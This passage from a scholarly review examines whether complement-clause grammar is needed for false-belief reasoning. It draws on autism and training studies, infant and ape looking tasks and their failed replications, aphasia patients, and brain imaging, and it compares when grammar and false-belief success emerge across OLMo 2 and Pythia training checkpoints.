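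Helen Tager-Flusberg proposed that autistic children rely on complement syntax to pass false-belief tests. A child may work out the right answer from a sentence such as "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket", even without the quick, flexible understanding of minds that other children use in everyday play. Psychologists call this compensation. Language models might similarly pass a written false-belief test by using the structure of the sentences, without understanding minds.

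In *Language and theory of mind in autism spectrum disorder*, Lind and Bowler (2009) tested the proposal. If only autistic children depend on complement syntax at this stage, their complement scores should predict their false-belief scores more strongly than other children's do. They matched autistic children and adolescents with a comparison group of the same age and vocabulary level, about half of whom had a general learning disability. Participants heard eight short stories, such as "She told her husband she saw a ghost but it was really a blanket", and had to report what the person had said. The only verbs that introduced complements in the stories were "say" and "tell". In the unexpected-contents task, the experimenter hid a tennis ball in a Pringles tube. Lind and Bowler analysed the two false-belief tasks separately, excluding from each analysis anyone who had failed that task's control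 questions.

| | Autistic group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Passed Sally–Anne | 26 of 48 | 40 of 48 |
| Correlation of complements with Sally–Anne | 0.50 | −0.03 |
| The same, controlling for vocabulary | 0.44 | −0.22 |
| Passed unexpected contents | 26 of 53 | 35 of 53 |
| Correlation of complements with unexpected contents | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| The same, controlling for vocabulary | 0.15 | 0.05 |

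The Sally–Anne results fit the proposal well. The correlation was significantly stronger in the autistic group, and vocabulary explained little of it. The groups did not differ on unexpected contents, and complements predicted nothing beyond vocabulary there. Lind and Bowler suggest that the Sally–Anne story may suit a verbal strategy better. That is possible, but the critical question about the Pringles tube was what the child's teacher would *say* was inside. A child who relies on sentences about what people say should find that question easier than one about where Sally will look.

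The Sally–Anne comparison is also a problem because only eight of the 48 children in the comparison group failed, which left very little variation for complement scores to predict. Complement scores do correlate strongly with performance in younger typically developing children, about half of whom fail. The autistic children may therefore be either compensating or learning about beliefs in the usual way at a later age, and the study does not show which. Lind and Bowler acknowledge that the connection may be unusual only for children at this level of development.

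The autistic group's results help answer the objection that the memory-for-complements test is really a false-belief task. If it were, children who do badly on false belief would also do badly on complements. But the autistic group did much worse than the comparison group on the Sally–Anne false-belief task and about as well on complements. The complements test therefore seems to measure something else, at least when it uses "say" and "tell".

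Tager-Flusberg and Robert Joseph also followed 20 autistic children for a year and found that their command of complements after verbs like "say" predicted their later false-belief performance. This order fits both the compensation proposal and the complement-syntax hypothesis. However, Lind and Bowler point out that the sample was too small for the analysis.

*Relationship between different types of complement syntax and false belief* compared two groups of Mandarin-speaking children: 30 autistic children, aged about seven on average, and 30 typically developing children of about five with similar vocabularies. One test used *yiwei* ("falsely think") followed by a full clause, as in a story about a girl who falsely thinks her mother is at the door. Another used sentences with a verb phrase as the complement, such as "Xiaoming forgot to bring a paintbrush".

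The researchers controlled for non-verbal intelligence, vocabulary and sentence comprehension, and for age in the autistic group. Scores on the *yiwei* sentences then explained a further 19% of the variation in spoken false-belief scores among the autistic children and 16% among the typically developing children. On a nonverbal picture-ordering task, the "forgot to" sentences explained a further 15% of the variation among the autistic children and the *yiwei* sentences another 5%, but neither predicted the typically developing children's scores.

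That difference fits the idea that autistic children rely more on language, but it doesn't fit de Villiers' account of why language helps, because clauses like "to bring a paintbrush" were the better predictor and make no claim that could be false. In the French-language research on language disorder, only clauses that could be false were related to false belief. The *yiwei* scores are as hard to interpret here as in the earlier Chinese studies, and with 30 children in each group and so many predictors, the exact percentages are not very reliable.

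Researchers have found other signs of compensation in adults with Asperger's syndrome, a former diagnosis for autistic people without delayed language. In one study, these adults passed spoken theory-of-mind tasks but did not show the same understanding on nonverbal tasks. Yet Meristo and colleagues found much the same pattern in eight deaf children with implants, who answered spoken false-belief questions better than chance but did not look at the right exit in the cat-and-mouse film. The pattern is not unique to autism, and it may reflect a lack of early conversation or the unreliability of looking tasks.

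### Whether autistic people lack theory of mind

The compensation proposal assumes that autistic people have an impaired theory of mind. The psychologist Morton Ann Gernsbacher and the rhetoric scholar M. Remi Yergeau reject this assumption in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (2019). They argue that many autistic people pass theory-of-mind tests, that many non-autistic people fail them, and that some of the best-known original findings have not replicated. They add that different tests often do not correlate with one another, that scores predict little about how autistic people behave in daily life, and that the tests depend heavily on language.

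More than half of Lind and Bowler's autistic participants passed the Sally–Anne task. In Peterson and Siegal's study, late-signing deaf children did as badly as autistic children, but nobody concludes from this that deaf people lack a theory of mind. Begby (2023), in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects*, questions whether failing a false-belief task shows such a deficit even in deaf people whose language is delayed. Autistic children and children with language disorder who have the same command of complements do about equally well on low-verbal picture stories, which suggests that language accounts for part of what looks like a social impairment.

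It seems unfair for a theory to treat a failure as evidence of a missing ability and a pass as evidence of a trick. Lind and Bowler partly avoid this by making a prediction that could have failed, and on one of their two tasks it did. Gernsbacher and Yergeau's criticism does not show that autistic and non-autistic people reach their answers in the same way, but without independent evidence of a different method, an autistic child who says that Sally will look in the basket deserves the same credit as any other child.

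Some autistic children have the grammar but still fail false-belief tests, so studying them helps separate grammar from false-belief success. It is harder to identify why they fail, because autistic children may also take part in fewer conversations, attend to other things during them, or find an experimenter's questions odd.

### Training complement clauses

*The Impact of Grammar on Mentalizing* reports the most direct test of whether teaching the grammar helps these children. The study included 16 autistic children (average age about eight), 20 with language disorder (about seven) and 24 developing typically (about four). All spoke French and did poorly on both complements and false belief. Half of each group practised complement clauses on a tablet and the other half practised vocabulary, two or three times a week for up to six weeks.

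The complement program is called DIRE, French for "to say". Children repeated sentences such as "The little girl screams that there is a spider in the bathtub", or matched pictures to them. The program did not use verbs like "think" and "believe". Vocabulary training used similar activities to teach words for colours, food, transport and animals.

Before and after training, the children answered six spoken false-belief questions and six low-verbal ones like the one about the boy who hooks a boot. In the complement group, the median score out of 6 rose from 0.5 to 4 on the spoken questions, from 2 to 5 on the low-verbal ones and from 1 to 6 on false complements. The vocabulary group learned new words but did not improve significantly on any of these measures. The improvement on the low-verbal questions suggests that complement training did more than help children understand the spoken questions.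 The benefit did not differ significantly between the three populations, but only eight autistic children had each kind of training, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

These gains are much larger than those in Boeg Thomsen and colleagues' trial with typically developing children, possibly because DIRE teaches more than grammar. It highlights the contrast between what people say and what is true, and its name also stands for the French for "differentiating ideas from reality via exercises". The control children practised words for vehicles, which taught them nothing about people being wrong. The control training therefore rules out attention, tablets and repeated tests as explanations, but the children who used DIRE may still have learned from seeing false reports exposed.

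The researchers' own model is consistent with this. Training raised the combined false-belief score by about 5 points out of 12, but only 2.4 of those points were mediated by the children's improved complement scores. The other 2.6 were a direct effect of training. Both tests took place after the training, so even the 2.4 points do not establish that the children's grammar improved before their false-belief reasoning.

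In *Training Syntax to Enhance Theory of Mind in Children with ASD* (2022), Durrleman, Bentea and colleagues repeated the program with 33 autistic children and 20 younger, typically developing children, this time without control training. Accuracy on false complements rose from 21% to over 70%, and both groups improved on spoken and low-verbal false-belief tasks. The autistic children had largely kept their gains four to six weeks later. On the spoken task, children with milder autistic traits gained 39 percentage points and those with stronger traits gained 20.

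The retest is encouraging, but without a control group we can't tell how much the children would have improved without training. The researchers chose children with low initial scores, and some of them would probably have scored higher on a second test anyway. The study also did not measure whether the children got on better with other people, which is what a family would most want to know.

Durrleman and colleagues also mention gains from the same approach in 30 children with language disorder and 21 deaf or hard-of-hearing children. Jessica Paynter and Candida Peterson used thought bubbles to teach 24 autistic children about beliefs, and these children also improved. A thought bubble can show both a false belief and who holds it, and de Villiers' original argument did not allow for a picture doing this. But the instructors also asked questions containing complement clauses, so it is unclear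 whether the children could have learned from the pictures alone.

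## Belief tracking without complement clauses in infants, apes and adults

Apes have no complement clauses, and infants have not yet mastered any. If either can reason about false beliefs, the complement-syntax hypothesis is wrong even on its developmental reading, which says only that children need the grammar to acquire the ability. Studies of adults can test the online reading, which says that people use complement clauses whenever they reason about a belief. Researchers can study adults who have lost their grammar through brain damage, or interfere with other adults' grammar for a few minutes by making them repeat speech.

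Infants and apes cannot answer a question about Sally, so researchers give them spontaneous-response tasks, which are nonverbal false-belief tasks that measure looking or helping.

### Looking longer, looking ahead and helping

In the most informative of the four versions of the experiment with the green and yellow boxes (Onishi and Baillargeon, 2005, *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*), infants saw the woman watch the toy move from the green box to the yellow one. She then shut the doors she had been looking through, and the toy went back to the green box. She now falsely believed that it was in the yellow box, where she had never reached before. If infants expected her to go to the toy or to repeat her earlier reaches, they should have expected her to reach into the green box. They looked longer when she reached into the green box, which suggests that they expected her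 to choose the yellow one.

In all four versions, two with true beliefs and two with false ones, infants looked longer when the woman's reach did not match her belief. A simple preference for unfamiliar reaches can't explain this. Heyes's novelty account also requires that infants in this last version forgot the toy had gone back. The statistical result was strong (p < 0.0001), but with only 56 infants, seven saw each combination of story and ending. Onishi and Baillargeon excluded another 14, four of them because they looked far longer than the rest of their group, and in groups of seven a few such exclusions could affect the result.

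Longer looking indicates that an infant was surprised, but not what the infant had expected. *Action Anticipation through Attribution of False Belief By Two-Year-Olds* (Southgate, Senju and Csibra, 2007) points out that young children tend to assume an ignorant person will get things wrong. An infant who knew only that the woman had missed the move could therefore be surprised when she reached into the correct box. The same shortcut, perceptual access reasoning, may help four-year-olds pass the standard task.

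Southgate and colleagues tried to rule it out by recording where 25-month-olds looked *before* anything happened, a method called anticipatory looking. On a screen, a puppet bear hid a ball in one of two boxes while a woman watched from behind a panel with a window above each box. The windows lit up, a chime sounded, and 1.75 seconds later she reached through the window above the ball. After two trials like this, a phone rang and she turned away. The bear then removed the ball from the scene. When she turned back and the windows lit up, an eye tracker recorded which window the child looked at first.

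Because the ball had been removed, neither box contained it. A child who thought only that the woman didn't know where the ball was had no reason to look at one window more than the other, and the child's own knowledge of where the ball was gave no reason to look at either box. There were also two versions of the story, so children could not succeed by always looking at the last place the ball had been, or the last place the woman had attended to.

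Seventeen of the 20 children looked first at the window above the box where the woman should have thought the ball was. They also looked at that window for almost twice as long as at the other (956 milliseconds against 496). But Southgate and colleagues had excluded 16 other children. Eleven of these had failed to look at the correct window in the second practice trial, when the woman knew where the ball was, and their failure turned out to be a sign of a problem with the method.

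In 2009 David Buttelmann and colleagues studied how infants helped an adult, not just where they looked. Each 18-month-old saw a toy moved from one box to another, either while the adult watched or without his seeing it. The adult then struggled to open the first box, which was now empty. If he had seen the toy move, he presumably wanted the box open for some other reason, and children tended to help him open it. If he hadn't, he presumably wanted the toy, and they tended to go to the other box, where it was.

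Helping someone requires a decision, so it looks more like ordinary reasoning than a glance does. But the child could help without representing what the adult believes, because an adult who doesn't know where his toy is could use help finding it, whatever he thinks is in the box in front of him. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) argue more generally that children could pass some of these tasks by tracking only whether another person knows something.

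### King Kong in the haystack

*Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2016) adapted Southgate's design for chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Apes have little reason to care where a woman looks for a ball, so the researchers filmed fights. In one film, a man in an ape costume, called King Kong, hit a human and hid in one of two haystacks. The human went away, King Kong left, and the human came back to look for him. In another, King Kong stole a stone and hid it in one of two boxes.

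Of the 40 apes that watched the first film, 30 looked at one of the haystacks as the human approached, and 20 of those looked first at the one where he would have thought King Kong was. This result could be luck (p = 0.098). In the second film, 17 of the 22 apes that looked at either box looked first at the one where the human would have thought the object was (p = 0.016). The combined results for the 29 apes that watched both films were clearer evidence (p = 0.001). The apes had followed the object's movements while the human was away, so they had not overlooked the change.

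The films were unlike anything the apes had seen before, so they probably had not learned what to expect in that exact situation. Krupenye and colleagues accept, however, that a general rule that people search for things where they last saw them could explain the results. They reply that infants and apes can use their own experience to work out what someone else sees. Infants and apes that have learned they can see through a screen that looks opaque appear to expect others to see through it too.

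Kano (2019) later used this idea in a false-belief test for apes. Some apes learned that a barrier was opaque, and others learned that they could see through one that looked the same from a distance. When an object was moved while an actor was behind such a barrier, only the apes that had found it opaque expected him to search in the wrong place. They could not have learned this by watching how people behave behind barriers. But working out what someone has seen is different from representing what he believes. An ape could use its own experience to decide whether the actor saw the object move, then apply the rule that people search where they last saw things.

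Apes also fail when they have to act on another's false belief, for example by choosing where to look for food. In two looking studies, monkeys succeeded when a person's belief was true but not when it was false. Krupenye and colleagues suggest that apes may have only an implicit understanding of false beliefs, or a less flexible one than people have. If so, language could still contribute to the understanding people have.

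### Failed replications

In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju, & Csibra (2007)*, Hernik, Kampis and colleagues (2022) repeated the two-window experiment with the original films and procedure. Two of the original researchers, Southgate and Csibra, took part. The team preregistered the study and tested 160 children aged 24 to 26 months at two labs, eight times as many children as in the original. They found that only about half the children looked to the correct window even when they did not need to consider the woman's beliefs. Those who did look ahead correctly in that case failed to do so when she had a false belief. The team concluded that the method is unsuitable for testing whether two-year-olds understand false beliefs.

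FORRT's *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to replicate the 2007 study, all of which failed. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, also failed to replicate such findings. They had to exclude many participants because they did not look ahead during the practice trials. Researchers can't use a false-belief trial to tell what children think if the children don't look ahead at all.

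*Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) describes a review by Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy of 65 published and unpublished studies of spontaneous-response tasks. They counted a replication as successful if it found all of the original main effects, partial if it found some, and failed if it found none. For every method, failures and partial successes together outnumbered full successes.

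In several of the partial successes, children looked or helped correctly when the other person had a true belief but performed at chance when the belief was false. We would expect this from a child who can tell a knowledgeable person from an ignorant one but has no idea what the ignorant person will do. Powell and colleagues have argued that the tasks that replicate well are those a child can pass by making this distinction, and that tasks requiring the child to attribute a belief do not replicate well.

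A 2019 meta-analysis by Pamela Barone and colleagues gives more support to the view that infants track false beliefs. Across 56 false-belief conditions with 1,469 infants under two, the odds of a correct response were about 1.76 to 1 (95% confidence interval roughly 1.4 to 2.2), or about 64% correct where chance is 50%. But the odds fell by about a tenth with each later year of publication. The first studies of a new effect often exaggerate it, because small studies vary a lot and journals are more likely to publish striking results. The average is therefore probably too high, though the meta-analysis gives no reason to think the true effect is zero.

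Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate responded to the failures in a joint commentary. Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and several colleagues (2018) agreed with some of its arguments but thought the three had underestimated how serious the failures were. They still considered it an open question whether infants have a rich theory of mind. The two sides then designed a study together.

### The bear and the mouse

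ManyBabies is an international network of laboratories that repeats important infant experiments with large samples. Its second project, ManyBabies 2, includes both researchers who produced the original findings and researchers who failed to replicate them. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the project's first results, from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults.

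Before turning to false beliefs, the researchers asked whether toddlers expect someone who knows where a thing is to behave differently from someone who doesn't. A child who can't make that distinction won't be able to track false beliefs either. The researchers also made a new film, because so many children had failed to look ahead during the old ones. A bear chases a mouse, which runs into a tunnel with two exits and hides in a box by one of them. The film resembles the cat-and-mouse film that other researchers showed to deaf toddlers. The bear follows the mouse into the tunnel, and an eye tracker or webcam records which exit the viewer watches. In pilot studies the new film did get viewers to look ahead, and nearly 70% of first looks went to the correct exit, among toddlers as well as adults.

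In the test, the mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other. In the knowledge condition, the bear watched it change boxes. In the ignorance condition, the bear saw the mouse enter the tunnel but then left and missed the rest. If viewers tracked what the bear knew, they should have looked more at the mouse's exit in the knowledge condition.

Zimmer, one of the collaborators, gives estimates for the first test trial which imply that adults spent about 58% of their looking time on the mouse's exit when the bear knew where the mouse was, and about 38% when it did not. Toddlers looked at the exit more when the bear did not know (about 66%) than when it did (about 56%). The data were about 21 times as likely if the toddlers' looking time differed between conditions as if it did not, so the difference was probably not noise. The evidence from their first looks was much weaker. Older toddlers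 were no closer to the adult pattern than younger ones.

Nobody had predicted this, and the researchers can only guess why. The ignorance condition left a slightly longer gap after the mouse first hid, so toddlers may have forgotten about the first box. In the knowledge condition, they had to follow two animals. While the mouse changed boxes, adults looked back and forth between the animals about twice as often as toddlers, and more often when the bear was watching. The toddlers kept their eyes mostly on the mouse, so many of them may never have noticed that the bear could see it. They may also have grown bored with another trial in which the bear watched the mouse hide.

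The researchers also offer an explanation that credits the toddlers with much more understanding. Perhaps they understood that the bear was lost and expected the mouse to signal to it from its box so that the game could go on. Nothing in the data supports this. Looking is a poor guide to what toddlers understand if the same look can mean either that a toddler misunderstood the scene or that she thought about it more deeply than the adults did.

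In the ignorance condition, the bear had not seen the mouse go into either box, so it had no false belief about which one the mouse was in. Yet adults mostly looked at the wrong exit, as they would if they thought the bear had a false belief. ManyBabies 2 plans to test adults on false beliefs next. Looking at the wrong exit in that test will not be enough to show that adults attribute a false belief to the bear, since they also do it when the bear is merely ignorant.

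The toddlers' results don't show that they lack theory of mind. The researchers had said beforehand that a negative result would be hard to interpret, because they had designed the film to match a later false-belief test rather than to be as simple as possible. But so far the best-supported version of the method cannot detect even whether toddlers distinguish knowledge from ignorance. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, draw a similar lesson from ten years of ManyBabies projects. Some infant findings replicate well and others do not, and larger samples alone cannot fix the methods' limitations.

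### What infants and apes might be representing

Even if the original findings are correct, their importance for de Villiers depends on what goes on in the infant's mind. Infants might simply store a combination of person, object and place, such as the woman, the toy and the green box, and look longer when something departs from it. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* offers another explanation that involves no beliefs, in which a person's interest in something spreads to the infant and affects how long the infant looks. Such explanations work better for looking times than for anticipatory looking, because there the child or ape has to pick out a place before the actor has done anything.

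The rule that people search where they last saw something fits both kinds of result. Onishi and Baillargeon had two answers to it. The first, that children are born with a system for interpreting behaviour in terms of goals, perceptions and beliefs, assumes what the experiment was meant to test. Their second and better answer was that they had found infants could also predict where a woman would search when she had not seen the toy disappear and had to infer its location from clues. If infants can do this for many kinds of clue, it is simpler to suppose that they attribute beliefs than that they know a separate rule for each. In 2005 this evidence consisted of conference talks, and it needs large replications because some other findings in the field have failed to replicate.

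An infant who uses the rule has to distinguish what she has seen from what the woman has seen, remember the difference and use it to make a prediction. These abilities are already part of theory of mind, and they require no grammar. In a sense, then, both sides agree that infants who pass these tasks keep track of other people's outdated information.

De Villiers and de Villiers can accept this, replying that spontaneous-response tasks do not require a child to explicitly represent the content of a belief. It would be enough to have what Apperly and Butterfill call registration, a simpler record of where someone last encountered an object. A child who chooses a picture for someone's thought bubble has to explicitly represent what that person believes, even if nobody speaks.

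De Villiers did not invent the distinction behind this reply to deal with awkward data, since her original argument was about how to represent a false proposition without asserting it. The distinction also helps explain why apes look in the right place but choose wrongly. Some results would count against the reply, although it could seem to let the hypothesis survive any success by an infant. If infants reliably expected people to act on mistakes about more than an object's location, such as taking one toy penguin for another, it would be hard to deny that they represent people's beliefs. The penguin experiment would therefore be a better one to repeat in many laboratories than another change of location.

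Zimmer and colleagues found that toddlers of 27 months already respond differently to "know" and "think", preferring the speaker who "knows". The children in Southgate's experiment were only two months younger, so although they had certainly not mastered complement clauses in de Villiers's sense, they may have begun to learn from the way people talk about knowing and thinking. Experiments with 15-month-olds and apes do not have this problem.

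The infant and ape evidence does not refute the developmental reading. The findings that would matter most have replicated poorly, and those that may hold up show something less than explicit reasoning about a false belief. The evidence does make one version of the hypothesis implausible, on which a creature without complement clauses can expect others to act only on how things really are, since even apes seem not to be limited in this way.

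### Adults who have lost their grammar

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, and agrammatic aphasia mainly affects grammar. In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man known as S.A., who knew the meanings of many single words but whose aphasia was so severe that he could not produce or understand a full sentence in speech or writing. He nonetheless passed false-belief tests that they had adapted so that he could follow them, and he also did well on tests of causal reasoning.

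S.A. could not understand sentences in general, so he presumably could not understand complement clauses. In *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient with severely impaired grammar* (2006), Ian Apperly, Dana Samson and colleagues directly tested another patient, P.H., on sentences with embedded clauses. P.H. did poorly on this and other grammar tests but did well on nonverbal false-belief tasks. Some of these tasks involved second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about beliefs, such as what Anne thinks Sally thinks.

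The second-order tasks make this case especially hard to reconcile with the online reading. Expressing a second-order belief in English takes one complement clause inside another. If people needed such clauses to think about what others believe, P.H. should have found these tasks the hardest in the study. P.H. also had to give deliberate answers, which infant tasks don't require, so de Villiers's reply that the infant tasks require no explicit representation applies less easily to him.

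A defender of the online reading could say that these men lost the ability to use grammar in speaking and listening, but that an inner grammar still structured their thoughts. Wolfram Hinzen's idea that grammar gives human thought its structure might be developed this way. Evidence from two patients cannot rule this out. But if a man can fail every test of grammar and still be said to have this inner grammar, it is unclear what evidence could show that thinking about beliefs does not require it.

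The two patients show that the ability to represent beliefs can outlast complement syntax, but this is compatible with the developmental reading. Both men had learned to speak as children and used complement clauses for decades before their illness. If the grammar helped them develop the ability, they could have kept the ability after losing the grammar, as someone who learned to add on her fingers can later add without them. Testing whether the ability can develop without the grammar requires people who never learned it, such as the deaf adults in Nicaragua who grew up without a full language. They did badly on false-belief tasks.

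### Repeating speech while judging beliefs

Patients like S.A. and P.H. are rare, and their brains may have adapted to the damage. Experiments on healthy adults avoid these problems by briefly occupying the participants' language abilities. In a 2007 experiment by Newton and de Villiers, repeating speech stopped adults from predicting the ending of a film about a false belief, but tapping a rhythm did not. Adults repeating speech could still choose the right ending when the character's belief was true.

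Later experiments suggest otherwise. In *Belief attribution despite verbal interference* (2011), Baudouin Forgeot d'Arc and Franck Ramus found that adults who were repeating speech could still work out what the characters in silent cartoons believed. James Dungan and Rebecca Saxe suspected that Newton and de Villiers's rhythm task had been too easy, so in 2012 they used a speech task and a rhythm task that interfered equally with memory for locations. Adults reasoned about false beliefs equally well during both tasks.

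Matching on memory for locations makes sense because anyone watching a false-belief film has to remember two places and who saw what. Equal performance in a single small experiment cannot rule out a modest contribution from language, such as silently telling oneself what has happened, but the online reading requires a larger one.

### The language network

Understanding sentences depends mainly on a set of regions in the left frontal and temporal lobes called the language network. This network is largely separate from the regions that respond to stories about thoughts, such as the right temporoparietal junction. If adults use grammar whenever they reason about a belief, the language network should be active while they do so, even without speech or text.

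Cory Shain, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues tested this on 151 people in *No evidence of theory of mind reasoning in the human language network* (2023). They located the language network separately in each person, because its exact position varies and averaging over many brains can make neighbouring regions appear to overlap. All the core language regions responded more to stories about false beliefs than to control stories, such as ones about outdated photographs. This result supports the online reading less than it seems to, because differences in the language of the two sets of stories accounted for most of it. When people watched a film without words, the core language regions did not respond more to the scenes about what characters were thinking.

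A scan can miss a small response, so it cannot show that a region contributes nothing. But the scanning evidence here agrees with the evidence from the patients, who are very few but show what people can do when the grammar is gone. Together with the later experiments on repeating speech, these findings make the online reading very unlikely, at least if "grammar" means the system people use to understand sentences.

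Imaging is less informative about the developmental reading, but in 2020 Charlotte Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues compared the brain structure of three- and four-year-olds with their scores on two kinds of false-belief task. Success on spoken tasks correlated with the structure of regions that adults use for theory of mind, including the temporoparietal junction. Success on nonverbal looking tasks correlated with the structure of other regions, which are also involved in attending to other people and taking their viewpoint. This is expected if infants' looking and four-year-olds' answers come from different abilities, and it supports de Villiers's decision to treat them separately. It does not show that grammar builds the later ability, because the spoken tasks, unlike the looking tasks, required an explicit judgement as well as language, and the children's brains were maturing in many ways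 at once.

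## When grammar and false-belief success appear in a language model's training

A child's grammar develops alongside her memory, self-control and social life, which makes it hard to say what lets her pass a false-belief test. Fewer things change at once when a developer pretrains a language model. The network's design stays fixed, and the model learns only from text, without social interaction. Because developers save checkpoints during training, researchers can also measure how much text a model had processed when it mastered grammar, and how much more it needed before it passed the test.

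### What the accounts predict for a model

If complement syntax is necessary for reasoning about false beliefs, as de Villiers holds, a language model cannot start to pass false-belief tests before it masters complement clauses. One model that did so would be a counterexample. Finding that every model masters the clauses first would support the hypothesis only weakly, because grammar might come first just by being easier to learn. Very few sentences in the training text are about someone who is mistaken about where an object is, while every sentence gives the model practice in grammar.

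If complement syntax is sufficient for understanding false beliefs, a language model should succeed on false-belief tasks soon after it masters that syntax. De Villiers doesn't claim that the syntax is sufficient, but a long delay in models would suggest that something other than grammar determines when false-belief success appears.

If false-belief understanding depends on general language ability, no single construction should matter much, and a model's false-belief scores should rise gradually as it gets better at handling text of all kinds. The conversation account predicts a similar pattern, but text in which people disagree should help more than, for example, the same amount of encyclopedia text. Heyes's cultural account also gives fairly good reason to expect models to succeed, since a large corpus contains a great deal of what people say about minds.

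Other accounts hold that understanding false beliefs depends on something text can't supply, such as experience with people or an inborn mechanism for representing beliefs. If so, a model might learn to answer questions about some false-belief stories correctly, but its success should stay fragile no matter how much text it is trained on.

### Where the comparison with children breaks down

Training corpora include novels, court reports and psychology textbooks that describe people who are mistaken and what they do next. On de Villiers's account, complement clauses give a child a tool for working out where Maxi will look. A model may have learned from hundreds of similar stories how they usually end, without needing that tool. This makes it easier for a model to succeed on false-belief tasks, but researchers then have more trouble interpreting that success.

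A model also cannot check what people say against what it sees, as a child can by looking at the plate after hearing "You said you ate your peas!" It can only compare sentences with each other. It can learn from a text that reports a false claim and then corrects it, but many texts never make the correction. A model may therefore need far more examples than a child, so slow learning by a model would not show that children learn slowly from the same sentences.

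A language model can relate each word of a story to all the earlier ones, so it doesn't have to hold two locations in mind as a three-year-old does. Forgetting is therefore an unlikely explanation when a model gets a short story wrong.

Even a perfect score would show only that text contains enough information for a model to produce the right answers, and children might still learn to produce them in another way. Hu and colleagues distinguish between giving the same answers as people and computing them in the same way, and that distinction applies to learning as well.

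### Sean's book

Most of the evidence on timing comes from one set of 192 short passages. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote them for *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* so that GPT-3, the OpenAI model they were testing, could not have seen them in training.

In one story, Sean finishes reading, puts his book in a box and takes a sweater out of a basket, and then Anna comes in. In the false-belief version, Anna moves the book to the basket while Sean is in the kitchen. In the true-belief version, he watches her move it before he goes to the kitchen. In both versions, he comes back wanting to read. The passage ends with "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the", and the model must supply the next word. The right answer is "box" if Sean didn't see Anna move the book and "basket" if he did.

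The sweater is there so that the story mentions the basket as often as the box. Each of the 12 stories has 16 versions, which combine the two states of knowledge, the two endings, and different orders of mention.

Researchers turn the model's probabilities into a single number, the log-odds of the original place against the new one:

log₂ [P(box) ÷ P(basket)]

If "box" gets a probability of 0.20 and "basket" gets 0.05, the log-odds are log₂ 4, or 2. A positive number is correct for a false-belief story, and a negative number for a true-belief story. Half of the passages are true-belief stories, so a model that always favoured the original place would score 50%. A score reliably above 50% means that what Sean saw affects the model's answer, but the model could still get most false-belief stories wrong.

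GPT-3 scored 74.5%, while the people Trott and colleagues tested on the same passages scored 82.7%. These were online workers who each read one passage and typed the missing word. The researchers excluded 513 of the 1,156 participants for giving a wrong answer about where the object had been at the start or the end. With everyone included, human accuracy drops to 55.8%. The human benchmark therefore depends a good deal on how one defines an attentive reader, and a careful adult would probably score higher than 82.7%.

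This version of GPT-3 had also been through post-training, which taught it to follow instructions. When the researchers scored the word each model produced, it got 73.4%, compared with 60.4% for the largest version without post-training. The smallest versions did no better than chance. Text prediction alone had given the largest model some sensitivity to what Sean knew, but we can't tell from these results when in training it appeared.

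### At least twelve times as much text

OLMo 2's published checkpoints make it possible to test when grammar and false-belief success appear during training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the checkpoints on the 192 passages and, for the model with 7 billion parameters, compared the results with a grammar test called BLiMP. BLiMP covers 67 grammatical phenomena with pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is acceptable. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The researchers used 100 examples of each phenomenon.

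The model scored above 80% on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, within its first 25 billion tokens of training, and its grammar did not get worse afterwards. It needed at least 300 billion tokens, twelve times as many, to settle above chance on the belief passages, and even then its performance was erratic.

This is strong evidence against the claim that mastering complement syntax quickly leads to success on false-belief tasks. The claim could still hold if the model learned complement clauses later than most of what BLiMP tests, taking hundreds of billions of tokens to master sentences like "She thinks that it is a bird". That is hard to believe, since such sentences are very common and the model was already handling a wide range of other constructions.

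The figure of 300 billion could mislead, though, because it comes from a score that combines true-belief and false-belief stories. On the false-belief stories alone, the 7-billion-parameter model got worse as training went on. The table shows the percentage of stories that each size of OLMo 2 answered correctly at the end of pretraining, averaged over the two endings.

| Parameters | False-belief stories | True-belief stories | All stories |
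|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 27% | 76% | 52% |
| 7 billion | 30% | 84% | 57% |
| 13 billion | 74% | 54% | 64% |
| 32 billion | 91% | 55% | 73% |

The 7-billion-parameter model named the original place in 30% of the false-belief stories and 16% of the true-belief ones. What the character saw made some difference, but like a three-year-old, the model mostly named the object's actual location. A psychologist would not count these scores as a pass for a child. The model became sensitive to belief at 300 billion tokens but still failed the false-belief stories at the end of pretraining, so the delay between learning grammar and passing these stories is even longer than the twelvefold figure suggests.

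The two larger models got most false-belief stories right but only about half of the true-belief ones, partly because the word "thinks" makes them more likely to answer with the original location. Scores combined across both story types still rise with model size, as expected if overall competence matters. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports the same association with size across 41 models.

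### Tracking the book before tracking the belief

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family of open models, to separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of how much text it was trained on. They couldn't do this with OLMo 2 alone. The Pythia models they tested range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 299 billion tokens. The three OLMo 2 models in the study were trained on between 3.9 and 5 trillion tokens.

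All the Pythia models stayed at chance throughout training, including the largest, which is nearly as big as the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 did not improve either, despite training on 4 trillion tokens. Only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improved, and only late in pretraining. Evidently, a model needs both enough parameters and enough training text to improve.

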